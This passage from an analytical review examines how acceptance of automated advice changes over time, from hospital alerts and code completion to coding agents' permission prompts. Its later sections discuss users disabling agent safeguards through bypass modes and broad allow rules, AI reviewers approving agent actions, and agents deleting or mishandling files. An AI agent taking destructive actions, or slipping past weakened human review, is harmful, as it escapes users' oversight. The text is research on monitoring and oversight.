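The researchers did not know how quickly physicians form such habits, so they tried three learning rates. The choice makes a large difference:

| Dismissals in a row | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
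| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Above 0.99 |

If the physician then acts on the 61st alert, habit strength at the fastest learning rate falls from nearly 1 to about 0.90. A few more dismissals would reverse most of that drop.

Habit strength predicted dismissal at all three learning rates and at every level of seniority. A one-standard-deviation rise in habit strength increased the odds that a physician would dismiss the next alert by 64% to 81%. With that rise, a physician who dismisses 91% of alerts would dismiss 94% or 95%. Wang and colleagues conclude that habitual dismissal reinforces itself and is hard to change once established.

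The formula is a weighted average of past responses in which recent ones count most, and it includes nothing about what a physician read or thought. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they used physicians' past dismissal rates instead. They have therefore shown that past dismissals predict later ones, which could be due to habit or to an alert that remained irrelevant to the same patient.

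A physician who considers every alert carefully could still dismiss 91% of them. For example, the physician might be responsible for the catheter in half of their catheter patients and act on the alert the first time it appears. If a colleague manages the catheter for the other half, the physician might dismiss the alert all ten times they open each of those patients' records. The physician would then dismiss ten alerts for every one they act on.

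After a dismissal, the next alert usually concerns the same patient, and the physician dismisses it about 95% of the time. After the physician acts on an alert, the next one must concern a new patient, and the physician dismisses it only 50% of the time. Past dismissals strongly predict later ones in this example, even though habit plays no part.

The New York records contain a similar pattern. When clinicians overrode the first reminder about a patient, they overrode 87.9% of the repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. A clinician may have overridden the repeats out of habit, or because the patient was still refusing the vaccine.

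Wang and colleagues compared each physician's decisions with that physician's own decisions at other times, so the result doesn't simply reflect a difference between dismissive and diligent physicians. They also adjusted for how many alerts the physician had received about the patient and how long ago the first one had appeared. But their data did not include whether the patient still needed the catheter or whether that physician was responsible for it.

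Habit strength correlated most strongly with dismissals at the fastest learning rate, at 0.42, compared with 0.35 at the middle rate and 0.23 at the slowest. At the fastest rate, about half of the weight falls on the physician's last seven alerts. Physicians received an average of about eight alerts about a given patient, so this version of habit strength may largely measure how they had been responding to the same patient. However, a habit that forms quickly would also produce this result.

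A better test would use only the first alert about each new patient. A physician's habit of dismissing the alert would carry over to a new patient, but the previous patient's reason for keeping a catheter would not. If physicians became more likely to dismiss these first alerts after a long run of dismissals, habit would be a much more convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues agree that their study does not establish cause and effect.

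### Why the three studies can all be right

People can start responding to alerts faster even when their acceptance rate is already too low to fall much further (a floor effect). A physician who dismisses nine out of ten alerts from the first day can hardly dismiss many more, but may go from reading each alert for six seconds to closing it in two.

The New York study could also easily have missed a drop proportionally as large as the one in Seoul. The Seoul doctors followed about 40% of alerts in the first year, so a 4.9-point rise in overrides lowered that share to about 35%, a relative drop of about 12%. The same relative drop in New York would take reminder acceptance from about 19% to 17%. Ancker and colleagues tracked the new reminders through monthly rates for only 46 clinicians, so such a small drop would be hard to see.

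The studies also covered different stages of a system's use. Overrides in Seoul rose only in the second year, whereas the New York analysis could include a new reminder after six months. The Singapore study counted exposures instead of months, and a physician who often opened the same records could reach 60 alerts quickly.

Responses also depend on the type of alert. A flu reminder concerns something a patient needs once a season. A dose warning may concern a different drug or patient each time, so doctors have more reason to keep reading it. The catheter alert repeated the same message until somebody acted on it, so physicians had far more practice at dismissing it.

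In the New York study, clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. In the Seoul study, doctors who received more drug alerts had a larger rise in overrides. Neither study can show that the number of alerts was the cause, because clinicians who received more alerts also had different patients and prescribed different drugs.

### Machine-learning alerts

Most of the alerts in these studies followed fixed rules. Machine learning could make alerts more relevant by finding patterns in many past cases, and clinicians might then keep responding to them for longer. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, studied a machine-learning alert system for a year at a hospital in Taiwan.

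The MedGuard system compares each prescription with associations between drugs and diagnoses in 1.3 billion earlier prescriptions. If a patient's record doesn't explain why they need a drug, MedGuard alerts the physician and suggests diagnoses that might be missing. In 2023, it flagged 10,006 of 438,558 prescriptions, or 2.28%. Physicians accepted at least one suggestion for about 57% of the flagged prescriptions.

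Acceptance still fell from 72% to 51% over the year, levelling off from about September. Desensitisation, learned distrust and growing skill would all produce a gradual fall like this.

Liu and colleagues suggest that physicians learned which diagnoses the system checked for and began to record the obvious ones unprompted. The remaining alerts would then concern harder cases, which physicians had better reason to reject. For example, if 60 of every 100 alerts are obvious and 40 are borderline, and physicians accept 90% of the obvious alerts and 45% of the borderline ones, they accept 72% overall. If they then prevent all but six of the obvious alerts, they accept about 51% of the 46 that remain, without becoming less attentive.

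In that example, alerts fall by more than half. If Liu and colleagues are right, the physicians who started in January should have triggered fewer alerts per prescription as the year went on. The monthly alert rate for the whole hospital ranged from 1.41% to 3.01%, but it also includes physicians who had just joined.

The arrival of new users could also explain much of the decline. The number of physicians using MedGuard rose from 17 at first to 39 by the seventh month and 44 by December. If the first 17 had continued to accept 72% of alerts and the 27 newcomers had accepted 38%, the overall rate would have fallen to 51%, assuming everyone received the same number of alerts.

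Such a difference between physicians is plausible because acceptance varied by specialty: 97% in ophthalmology, 39% in neurology, 11% in haematology and oncology, and 0% in surgery and rheumatology. Rheumatologists often prescribe omeprazole to protect the stomachs of patients taking steroids. MedGuard would suggest a diagnosis of reflux disease or an ulcer for these patients, and rejecting that suggestion keeps a false diagnosis out of their records.

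Liu and colleagues, some of whom work for MedGuard's developer, AESOP Technology, adjusted the trend for patients' age and sex, but not for physician or specialty. They could use the staggered start to compare physicians who joined in July with those who had used the system since January, ideally within the same specialty. Because the hospital did not choose the starting dates at random, this comparison would be weaker than Wang and Baiocchi's double wedge design, but it would at least include newcomers.

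An overall response rate can't show whether clinicians are losing interest. COMPOSER, a machine-learning system in San Diego, warns emergency staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* reports that nurses dismissed only 5.9% of its alerts over five months. One likely reason, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, is that COMPOSER labels unusual cases as indeterminate to reduce false alarms. The nurses chose from a standard set of responses, so a nurse who did not dismiss an alert may still have doubted that the patient had sepsis.

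Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, studied a Korean system that warns of possible cardiac arrest. Of 830 patients with high risk scores, 58.9% later received a specialist consultation, intensive care or a formal decision to forgo life support. The researchers looked at each patient's first high score and did not report a trend in doctors' responses. They could not tell how many of these patients would have received the same care without an alert.

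Repeated alerts are common, and Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing how often the same clinician sees the same alert about the same patient. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed.

Silencing repeats is riskier when a patient's condition can change within hours. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* estimates that muting further alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false. More seriously, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* finds that patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and muting the system after that alarm can suppress a later warning when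 sepsis is close. With muting, the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from others fell to 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

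## Records of advice to support staff, programmers and judges

Hospital alerts are usually meant to make doctors stop and reconsider. Advice can also help people finish what they are already doing, for example by drafting the next message to a customer. Workers who receive this kind of advice have often accepted more of it over time.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines. A chat lasted about 40 minutes. Starting mainly in late 2020, 1,636 of them gained access to an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

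The company that made the assistant counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. The researchers excluded messages for which the assistant made no suggestion, as happened when it had too little training data on a problem. Workers followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of the monthly rates ran from 23% to 50%. These rates include replies that workers would have typed anyway, such as greetings.

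### Five months of rising acceptance

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided workers into thirds by how many suggestions they followed in their first month. The top third followed just over 50% and kept doing so. The bottom third began below 20% and increased their rate by more than half within five months, to roughly 30%. An earlier draft gave the bottom third's final rate as just over 50%, but that doesn't fit a rise of this size, and the later manuscript omits it.

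Some of the bottom third's rise could be due to chance. A worker who happened to get unhelpful suggestions in the first month would land in the bottom third and then return to a more typical rate. But chance should also have lowered the top third's rate, which held steady.

Acceptance also rose when the researchers grouped workers by experience, which avoids this problem. Workers with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions at first, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but both rates rose and were equal after five months. Acceptance rose at every skill level, and also when the researchers compared each worker's monthly rate with that worker's own average, so the departure of sceptical workers does not fully explain the rise.

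The assistant's makers updated it with new data during the study, so it might have improved. However, workers who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much productivity in their first month as those who had started earlier. The staggered start would also allow a comparison of new and experienced users in the same month, although managers chose who started when rather than assigning start times at random.

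Workers may also have learned to write like the assistant. They would then type more replies that resemble its suggestions, even without reading them, which would raise measured acceptance under the counting rule. There is some evidence of this change. After workers gained access to the assistant, their chats became less like their earlier ones, and the language of high- and low-skilled workers became more alike.

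### Gains for those who followed the advice

Access to the assistant increased the problems workers resolved per hour by 15% on average. The average worker resolved about 2.2 chats per hour. The 20% of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month resolved 0.21 more chats per hour with the assistant, and the 20% who followed the most resolved 0.43 more.

Following more suggestions may not have caused the larger gain. The researchers compared each worker with their own earlier performance, which controls for fixed differences in ability but not for differences in how useful the suggestions were. Suppose the assistant is excellent on payroll questions and useless on everything else. Workers who handle payroll would follow it often and gain a lot, while their colleagues would sensibly ignore it and would not benefit from following it more.

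Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that this can't be the whole explanation, because workers who followed few suggestions at first later followed more. The increase is reasonable evidence that many workers came to find the suggestions more useful than they had expected, but it doesn't show how much of the productivity gap came from following them. The company could have measured that by randomly encouraging some workers to try more suggestions.

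Even the workers who followed the fewest suggestions became about 10% more productive. They may have read suggestions and put the useful parts in their own words, or relied on the links to technical documents. A low acceptance rate can therefore understate how much people use a tool.

The most skilled fifth of workers showed no clear gain in problems resolved per hour. The share of their chats that ended in a solution fell slightly, as did their customers' satisfaction. Yet they increased their acceptance of recommendations as fast as less skilled workers did.

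These workers may have been developing automation bias, or they may have accepted adequate suggestions to avoid the effort of writing better replies. The researchers raise the second possibility and warn that it could harm later versions of the assistant, which are trained on the chats of top performers. Nobody judged whether individual suggestions were right, so we can't tell from the records whether top performers accepted more bad suggestions or more suggestions of every kind. The quality losses are also an effect of having the assistant, whether or not workers followed its suggestions, so distraction could have caused some of them.

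### What happened during outages

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. These outages let the researchers see how workers managed without it, which gave a rough idea of how using it had affected their skills.

When the assistant was working, chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before workers had access to it. During outages, chats were hardly shorter for workers who had used the assistant for one month but clearly shorter for those who had used it for three months. Workers in the top third for following suggestions became faster during outages, while those in the bottom third showed no consistent improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that workers learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

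However, some of the improvement began before workers had the assistant. In the earlier draft's detailed results, the chats of workers who later followed the most suggestions were about 3 to 4 minutes shorter just before access than in the earliest periods shown. These workers may have been improving quickly for other reasons, and part of their later gains during outages could be a continuation of that trend.

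Outages were also rare, so the estimates are imprecise. For the workers who followed the fewest suggestions, they range from chats about 9 minutes longer than before access to about 9 minutes shorter. The outage analysis measured only chat length, so a worker who gave quick but wrong answers would appear to have learned. The results are still mildly reassuring, because workers who had become dependent on the assistant should have slowed down when it failed.

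### Why acceptance rates differ between coding tools

Code-completion tools give programmers a similar kind of advice. They show grey text after the cursor, and the programmer can press a key to accept it or keep typing. Acceptance rates for the tools of the early 2020s varied widely, partly because companies counted differently.

In *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) report on CodeCompose, a tool for programmers at Meta. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) cover a tool for Ansible, a language for automating the management of computer systems. They also list rates for other tools, including one that Google used internally. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025) describes how a business-data company with over 400 developers used Copilot,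 a widely sold coding assistant.

| Tool | What the rate covers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeCompose | Suggestions shown for at least 750 milliseconds | 22% |
| Google's internal tool | Single-line suggestions | 25% |
| Google's internal tool | Multi-line suggestions | 34% |
| Copilot at Zoominfo | Suggestions | 33% |
| Copilot at Zoominfo | Lines of code | 20% |
| Ansible Lightspeed | Suggestions accepted at first | 65.9% |
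| Ansible Lightspeed | Suggestions kept without major changes | 49.1% |

AI models now write much better code than these tools did, so the rates are a poor guide to how often programmers accept suggestions today, but the problems with counting accepted suggestions are the same.

Meta's rate covers 4.5 million suggestions that about 16,000 programmers saw in 2023. The company excluded any suggestion that was on screen for less than three-quarters of a second, because the programmer might not have had time to read it. If a programmer typed past 400 of 1,000 suggestions almost as soon as each appeared and accepted 132 of the other 600, the acceptance rate would be 22% under Meta's rule but 13% if every suggestion counted.

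This rule could also hide a loss of attention. If the programmer later types past 500 suggestions immediately and accepts 110 of the other 500, the acceptance rate is still 22%, even though the programmer accepts a sixth fewer suggestions than before. If applied to the Singapore catheter alerts, Meta's rule would have removed many of the fastest dismissals, which are some of the best evidence that physicians weren't reading the alerts.

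The two Copilot rates differ because programmers accepted shorter suggestions more often. Suppose 100 suggestions contain 300 lines of code. If programmers accept 33 suggestions and 20% of the lines, the accepted suggestions contain 60 lines, an average of 1.8 each. The 67 rejected ones contain 240 lines, an average of 3.6 each. A longer suggestion has more lines that could be wrong. If each line has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, all the lines in a six-line suggestion are right only 26% of the time.

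Yet Google's programmers accepted multi-line suggestions more often than single-line ones, and Ansible Lightspeed's suggestions averaged six lines. Lightspeed made a suggestion only after the user had described a task in words and pressed Enter, so its users had effectively asked for help. Most code-completion tools make suggestions unprompted.

Lightspeed users also deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted. Sahoo and colleagues think some people found the grey text hard to read and accepted suggestions just to look at them properly. Others may have been trying out different descriptions of the same task.

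The researchers therefore proposed a "strong acceptance rate", which excludes suggestions that users deleted or changed by half or more. It also excludes those in which users changed the name of the module, the part of the code that determines what action to perform. Users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions at first, and 30,483 passed this stricter test.

The stricter rate slightly undercounts acceptances. In 346 cases, it counted a correct suggestion as rejected because the user replaced the module's full name with a shorter name for the same module. Both rates also leave out the nearly two-thirds of Lightspeed's 10,696 users who used it on only one day, many of whom may have left because the suggestions were poor.

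### Acceptance by months of use

In *Sea Change in Software Development*, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards examined data from 934,533 Copilot users. On average, users accepted nearly 30% of the suggested code. The acceptance rate rose over time and was particularly high among less experienced programmers. ITPro's news report *GitHub* gives Copilot acceptance rates of 28.9% for the first three months of use and 32.1% for the next three, including close to 34% in the sixth month.

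Programmers may have learned where Copilot was reliable and how to get better suggestions from it, for example by writing a clear comment first. Copilot may also have improved, since ITPro reports an acceptance rate of only 26% at launch. Dohmke worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, and so had an interest in showing that customers found it more useful over time.

The average could also rise if dissatisfied users left. Suppose 60 of 100 users accept 35% of suggestions and the other 40, who are less satisfied, accept 20%. If they all see the same number of suggestions, the overall rate is 29%. If half of the less satisfied group stops using the tool, the rate rises to about 31%, and if all of them stop, it rises to 35%. Copilot's reported rise falls within this range, so it could have happened without any user accepting a larger share of suggestions.

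GitHub could check this by following only people who used Copilot in all six months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked individual workers, so their evidence that acceptance rises with use is stronger, even though their study was much smaller.

### Past acceptance and the next suggestion

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether a programmer would accept it. They analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Programmers who had accepted a larger share of recent suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. Their model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would be right half the time.

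This resembles the Singapore finding that past dismissals predict later ones, but it is even weaker evidence of habit because Wang and colleagues compared physicians with themselves at other times, while Jiang and colleagues compared accepted and rejected suggestions across programmers. Suppose one programmer writes routine code and accepts 60% of suggestions, while another works on an unusual problem and accepts 10%. Each programmer's history would help predict the next response, even if both read every suggestion carefully and neither's acceptance rate ever changed.

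Two other results in the study support this explanation. Accepted suggestions also tended to come from projects with higher past acceptance rates, which would make sense if the tool suited some projects better than others. One of the two most important predictors was the version of the programmer's editing software. The company said this was correlated with the version of the AI model, so programmers using different versions may have received suggestions of different quality.

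Programmers who went longer, on average, between suggestions were also more likely to accept them. This could mean that frequent suggestions overload people, and several programmers had complained that they broke their concentration. But a programmer who already knows what to write may type quickly, trigger many suggestions and need none of them.

The company could test for habit by planting bad suggestions. A programmer who accepts out of habit should become more likely to accept one after a long run of acceptances, while a programmer who accepted the earlier suggestions because they were good should still reject it.

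Jiang and colleagues propose hiding suggestions that a programmer will probably reject. This would reduce interruptions, but it would raise the acceptance rate without changing anyone's behaviour. If programmers would accept 30 of 100 suggestions, and the filter hides 50 that include only 2 of those 30, the rate rises from 30% to 56%. The filter could also make early distrust last longer, because a programmer who rejected many poor suggestions would then see fewer suggestions and might not notice that the tool had improved.

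### Kentucky judges and risk scores

The stakes are much higher when judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a score that estimates the risk of releasing the defendant. Judges were expected to release people with low or moderate scores without money bail, but they could decide otherwise if they gave a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. Over the following years, they drifted back towards their earlier practice.

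Judges may have returned to old habits, but they may also have learned from the results. Stevenson found that missed court dates and crime by released defendants had increased, and a judge who saw this might reasonably have become more cautious. Judges also tend to hear about it when a released defendant commits a crime, but they can't observe whether a defendant they detained would have stayed out of trouble. Their experience could therefore make the score's advice to release people seem worse than it is.

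The law applied across the state at once, so the study could not compare experienced judges with judges who were just starting to use the scores. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in 2013, which makes the later decisions harder to compare with the first ones. Judges appointed several years after the law could provide a partial comparison. If they followed the scores more often than experienced judges with similar cases, exposure would be a more likely cause of the decline. But new judges may differ in other ways, and they probably learn from their colleagues.

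### Why acceptance rises in some settings and falls in others

Following advice is easy in some of these settings and costly in others.

| Advice | What following it involves | What refusing it involves | When the person learns whether it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | Sending the suggested text | Writing a reply | Often within minutes |
| Code completion | Pressing a key | Writing the code | When the code runs, or much later |
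| Catheter alert | Ordering the catheter's removal | One click, though the alert returns | Seldom |
| Advice to release a defendant | Taking responsibility for the release | Giving a reason | Mostly when a release goes wrong |

For suggestions that save work, a simple calculation shows when accepting them is worthwhile. Suppose a right suggestion saves time *s* and a wrong one costs time *r* to repair. If *p* is the chance that the suggestion is right, accepting it saves time on average when:

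*p* > *r* / (*r* + *s*)

If writing six lines of code takes 60 seconds and deleting a bad suggestion takes 5, a programmer should accept any suggestion with more than about an 8% chance of being right. This could explain why Lightspeed users accepted so many suggestions that they soon deleted. If a mistake goes unnoticed and later takes ten minutes to fix, a suggestion needs about a 91% chance of being right to be worth accepting. A high acceptance rate is therefore sensible when errors are obvious and easy to undo, but risky when they are hidden.

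People's initial expectations also affect whether acceptance rises or falls. Those who underestimate a tool should accept more of its advice as they learn how good it is, and those who overestimate it should accept less. The experienced support workers started out more sceptical than their newer colleagues and caught up within five months. Physicians in Taiwan, by contrast, accepted a smaller share of MedGuard's alerts as the year went on. Both groups could have been learning how useful the advice was.

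Researchers could test this explanation by telling newcomers how often the advice is right. If learning about accuracy caused the change, informed newcomers should start close to the rate that experienced users reach. If desensitisation or habit caused it, they should start near the usual rate for newcomers and change with repetition.

People who trust a tool too much have more chances to discover their mistake than people who trust it too little. A support worker who sends a bad suggestion will often see the customer's annoyance, but one who ignores a good suggestion never finds out how the customer would have reacted. This may be why the most sceptical third of support workers still followed only about 30% of suggestions after five months. Judges also see the result of advice to release someone only if they follow it. But they hear mostly about bad outcomes, so even good advice can lose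 their trust.

Pay can lead people to accept more advice, even when it isn't very good. The support workers earned bonuses, which managers estimated at 20% to 40% of take-home pay, that depended mostly on how many chats they handled per hour and how many problems they resolved. A skilled worker who handled slightly more chats by sending adequate suggestions might have lost little money, even if customers were less satisfied. Hospital doctors seldom have such a direct reason to follow an alert, and acting on one usually adds to their work.

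These settings differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which factor matters most. A company could find out by changing one factor at a time for randomly chosen staff. For example, it could show some support workers how customers responded to suggestions that their colleagues had used. If those workers' acceptance rose mainly for suggestions that customers liked, the feedback would have improved their judgement, not just made them more compliant.

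## Records of permission requests from coding agents

A programmer can delete a bad code suggestion after accepting it, but a coding agent acts as soon as the programmer approves its permission prompt, and some of its actions, such as deleting a database, are hard to reverse. Approving and refusing each take only a click, but refusing may delay the programmer's task.

Claude Code runs tools that can't change anything, such as file search, without asking the user. For other actions, according to Anthropic's documentation, the program first blocks anything that a "deny" rule forbids, then applies the session's permission mode, then looks for an "allow" rule that the user has set. It prompts the user only if none of these steps allows or blocks the action. Users can therefore switch off some or all of the prompts.

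| What the user chooses | What still produces a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual mode | Commands and file changes that no rule covers |
| A standing rule that allows certain commands | Everything the rule does not cover |
| Automatic acceptance of file edits | Mainly commands |
| Auto mode | Few actions, mostly after the automated check has blocked something |
| Bypass mode | Practically nothing, although deny rules still block |

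Other agents ask for permission at different points. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. According to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's documentation, Codex needs approval for actions such as using a blocked network connection or editing files outside the permitted folders. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the permission prompts of many products. The agent Devin seeks approval for a whole plan and later for the finished code, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users edit an action before approving it. An edited action is neither a plain approval nor a refusal, so approval rates from different agents are not directly comparable.

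### Approval rates of 93% and 97%

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. The override rate had apparently fallen from 7% to 3% in five months.

These figures don't form a reliable trend because they may come from different users, prompts and settings. Anthropic published them in separate articles and did not describe the sample for either. The user base also doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Newer AI models may have proposed fewer bad commands, and some users switched to auto mode after it appeared in March.

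Departures alone could produce a change of this size. Suppose 50 cautious users refuse 13% of prompts, 50 others refuse 1%, and everyone sees the same number of prompts. The refusal rate is then 7%. If 40 of the cautious users switch to auto mode, the rate among the remaining users falls to 3%, although nobody has become less careful. If less cautious users left instead, the rate would rise.

A high approval rate is also weak evidence of inattention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI built to judge Codex's requests in place of the user. It approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of the company's own traffic. A reviewer that never tires may therefore approve even more requests than people do, because most are harmless. The team measured this rate against requests that users had approved,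 and did not publish how often users refuse. Better evidence of habitual approval comes from the planted-error test described earlier, in which most of the 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command.

Claude Code's users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely than individual actions, which is plausible because the plan determines what the programmer will get. The figure at least shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes.

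However, a plan, like a long code suggestion, contains more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and the user finds each step acceptable 97% of the time, independently of the others. The user would find every step acceptable 61% of the time, and so would reject 39% of plans. Anthropic's two figures could therefore both arise even if users scrutinize plans and single actions equally. Some rejections may also be requests for a small change.

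### Standing rules and bypassed checks

Many users have stopped seeing most of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At some time, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

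Many of the rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule had effectively given up reviewing shell commands if the figures cover all users, and about half had if they cover only those with rules.

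Trębacz and colleagues found similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Others switched to Codex's Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox.

These choices change which prompts are counted. Suppose an agent runs 100 commands, 80 of them Python programs. The user approves all 80 and 16 of the other 20, an approval rate of 96%. The user then writes a rule allowing Python. If the agent runs the same 100 commands again, only the other 20 produce prompts, and the approval rate falls to 80% even though the user makes the same decisions about them. An organisation might conclude that the user had become more careful, although nobody is checking the Python programs any more.

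A click on "don't ask again" appears in the records as a single approval but may authorise hundreds of later actions. If the people who approve everything move to bypass mode, the approval rate among the remaining users falls even though fewer actions get human review.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. Prompts that displayed commands without explaining their effects contributed to the problem in 31 reports. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

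That explanation is reasonable, but the reports can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that begin in bypass mode. If the reports came from similar users, sessions without prompts would barely be over-represented. But the reports also cover other agents, and people may be less willing to report an accident after switching off the safeguards.

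Even the number of people using each mode may not reflect deliberate choices. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, put a pre-ticked box in its approval prompt. In the user forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a staff member confirmed that clicking "Run" with the box ticked switched the user to automatic review. Someone who approved the command out of habit could therefore have changed the setting without noticing. In another thread, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a staff member defended the design by saying that automatic review is safer for people who "simply click Run on every command without thinking".

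### More auto-approval and more interruptions

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they gained experience. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

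Anthropic interprets these results as a change in supervision strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Fatigue could also explain the rise in auto-approval, because people tired of prompts have a reason to switch them off. Both explanations could apply to the same person, who might be tired of approving individual commands but still watch the work closely.

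If the strategy explanation accounts for the whole rise in interruptions, users interrupt at a fixed rate in each mode and the rise comes only from their spending more time in auto-approval. Assuming sessions in both modes contain the same number of turns, Anthropic's figures would then imply that users interrupt about 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% without it. Anthropic could test the explanation by comparing these with the actual rates. If the real gap is much smaller, something else must also have raised interruptions.

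Users who interrupt an agent more often aren't necessarily paying closer attention to risk. According to Anthropic's AI-based classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they stop the agent to correct it or add context in about 3% of turns.

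Interrupting an agent works well when it spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it can come too late when a command deletes files, because the command may finish before the user has read it. Irreversible actions like this seem to be rare. In a separate Anthropic sample from software that other companies had built on its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

User drop-out could explain much of the rise in auto-approval. Someone who signed up on 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study must have averaged about five sessions a day. Most people don't use a coding agent that heavily, so the experienced group is probably very different from the new users. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the other 80 do, the auto-approval rate rises from 20% to 40% without anyone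 changing their behaviour.

Drop-out can explain the interruptions as well only if the people who stayed were more inclined to interrupt from the beginning, which is possible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions, using an AI model to rate how well users understood the subject they were working on. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If novices are also more likely to stop using the product, the experienced group will contain a larger share of people who know enough to notice and correct the agent's mistakes.

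Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks are another possible cause. The June study estimates that the value of an average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The February study included only people who had joined recently, so their later sessions also took place later in this period, and their tasks may have changed along with their habits.

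Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate. A prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions on average, and one from an expert to about 12. If new users resemble novices and experienced users resemble experts, new users' rate of 5% of turns is one interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' rate of 9% is about 0.75 per 100. Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but supervise each action less. The comparison is rough, because someone can be an expert in the subject and still be new to Claude Code.

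Anthropic could rule out drop-out as an explanation by comparing early and late behaviour on similar tasks only among users who reached 750 sessions. It could also compare these users with new users in the same month to separate the effect of experience from that of changes in the agent.

Independent records give the strategy explanation less support. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed stable even though the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code more than doubled in eight months. If people generally compensated for delegating more by interrupting more, the rate should have risen.

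The study did not track each user's experience or permission settings, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result. Its volunteers also knew that others could read their sessions, which may have made them more careful. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, which programmers can do even if they let every command run.

### Harm in flagged sessions

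To see how much harm occurred under each kind of supervision, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from account holders who had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and judged how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action.

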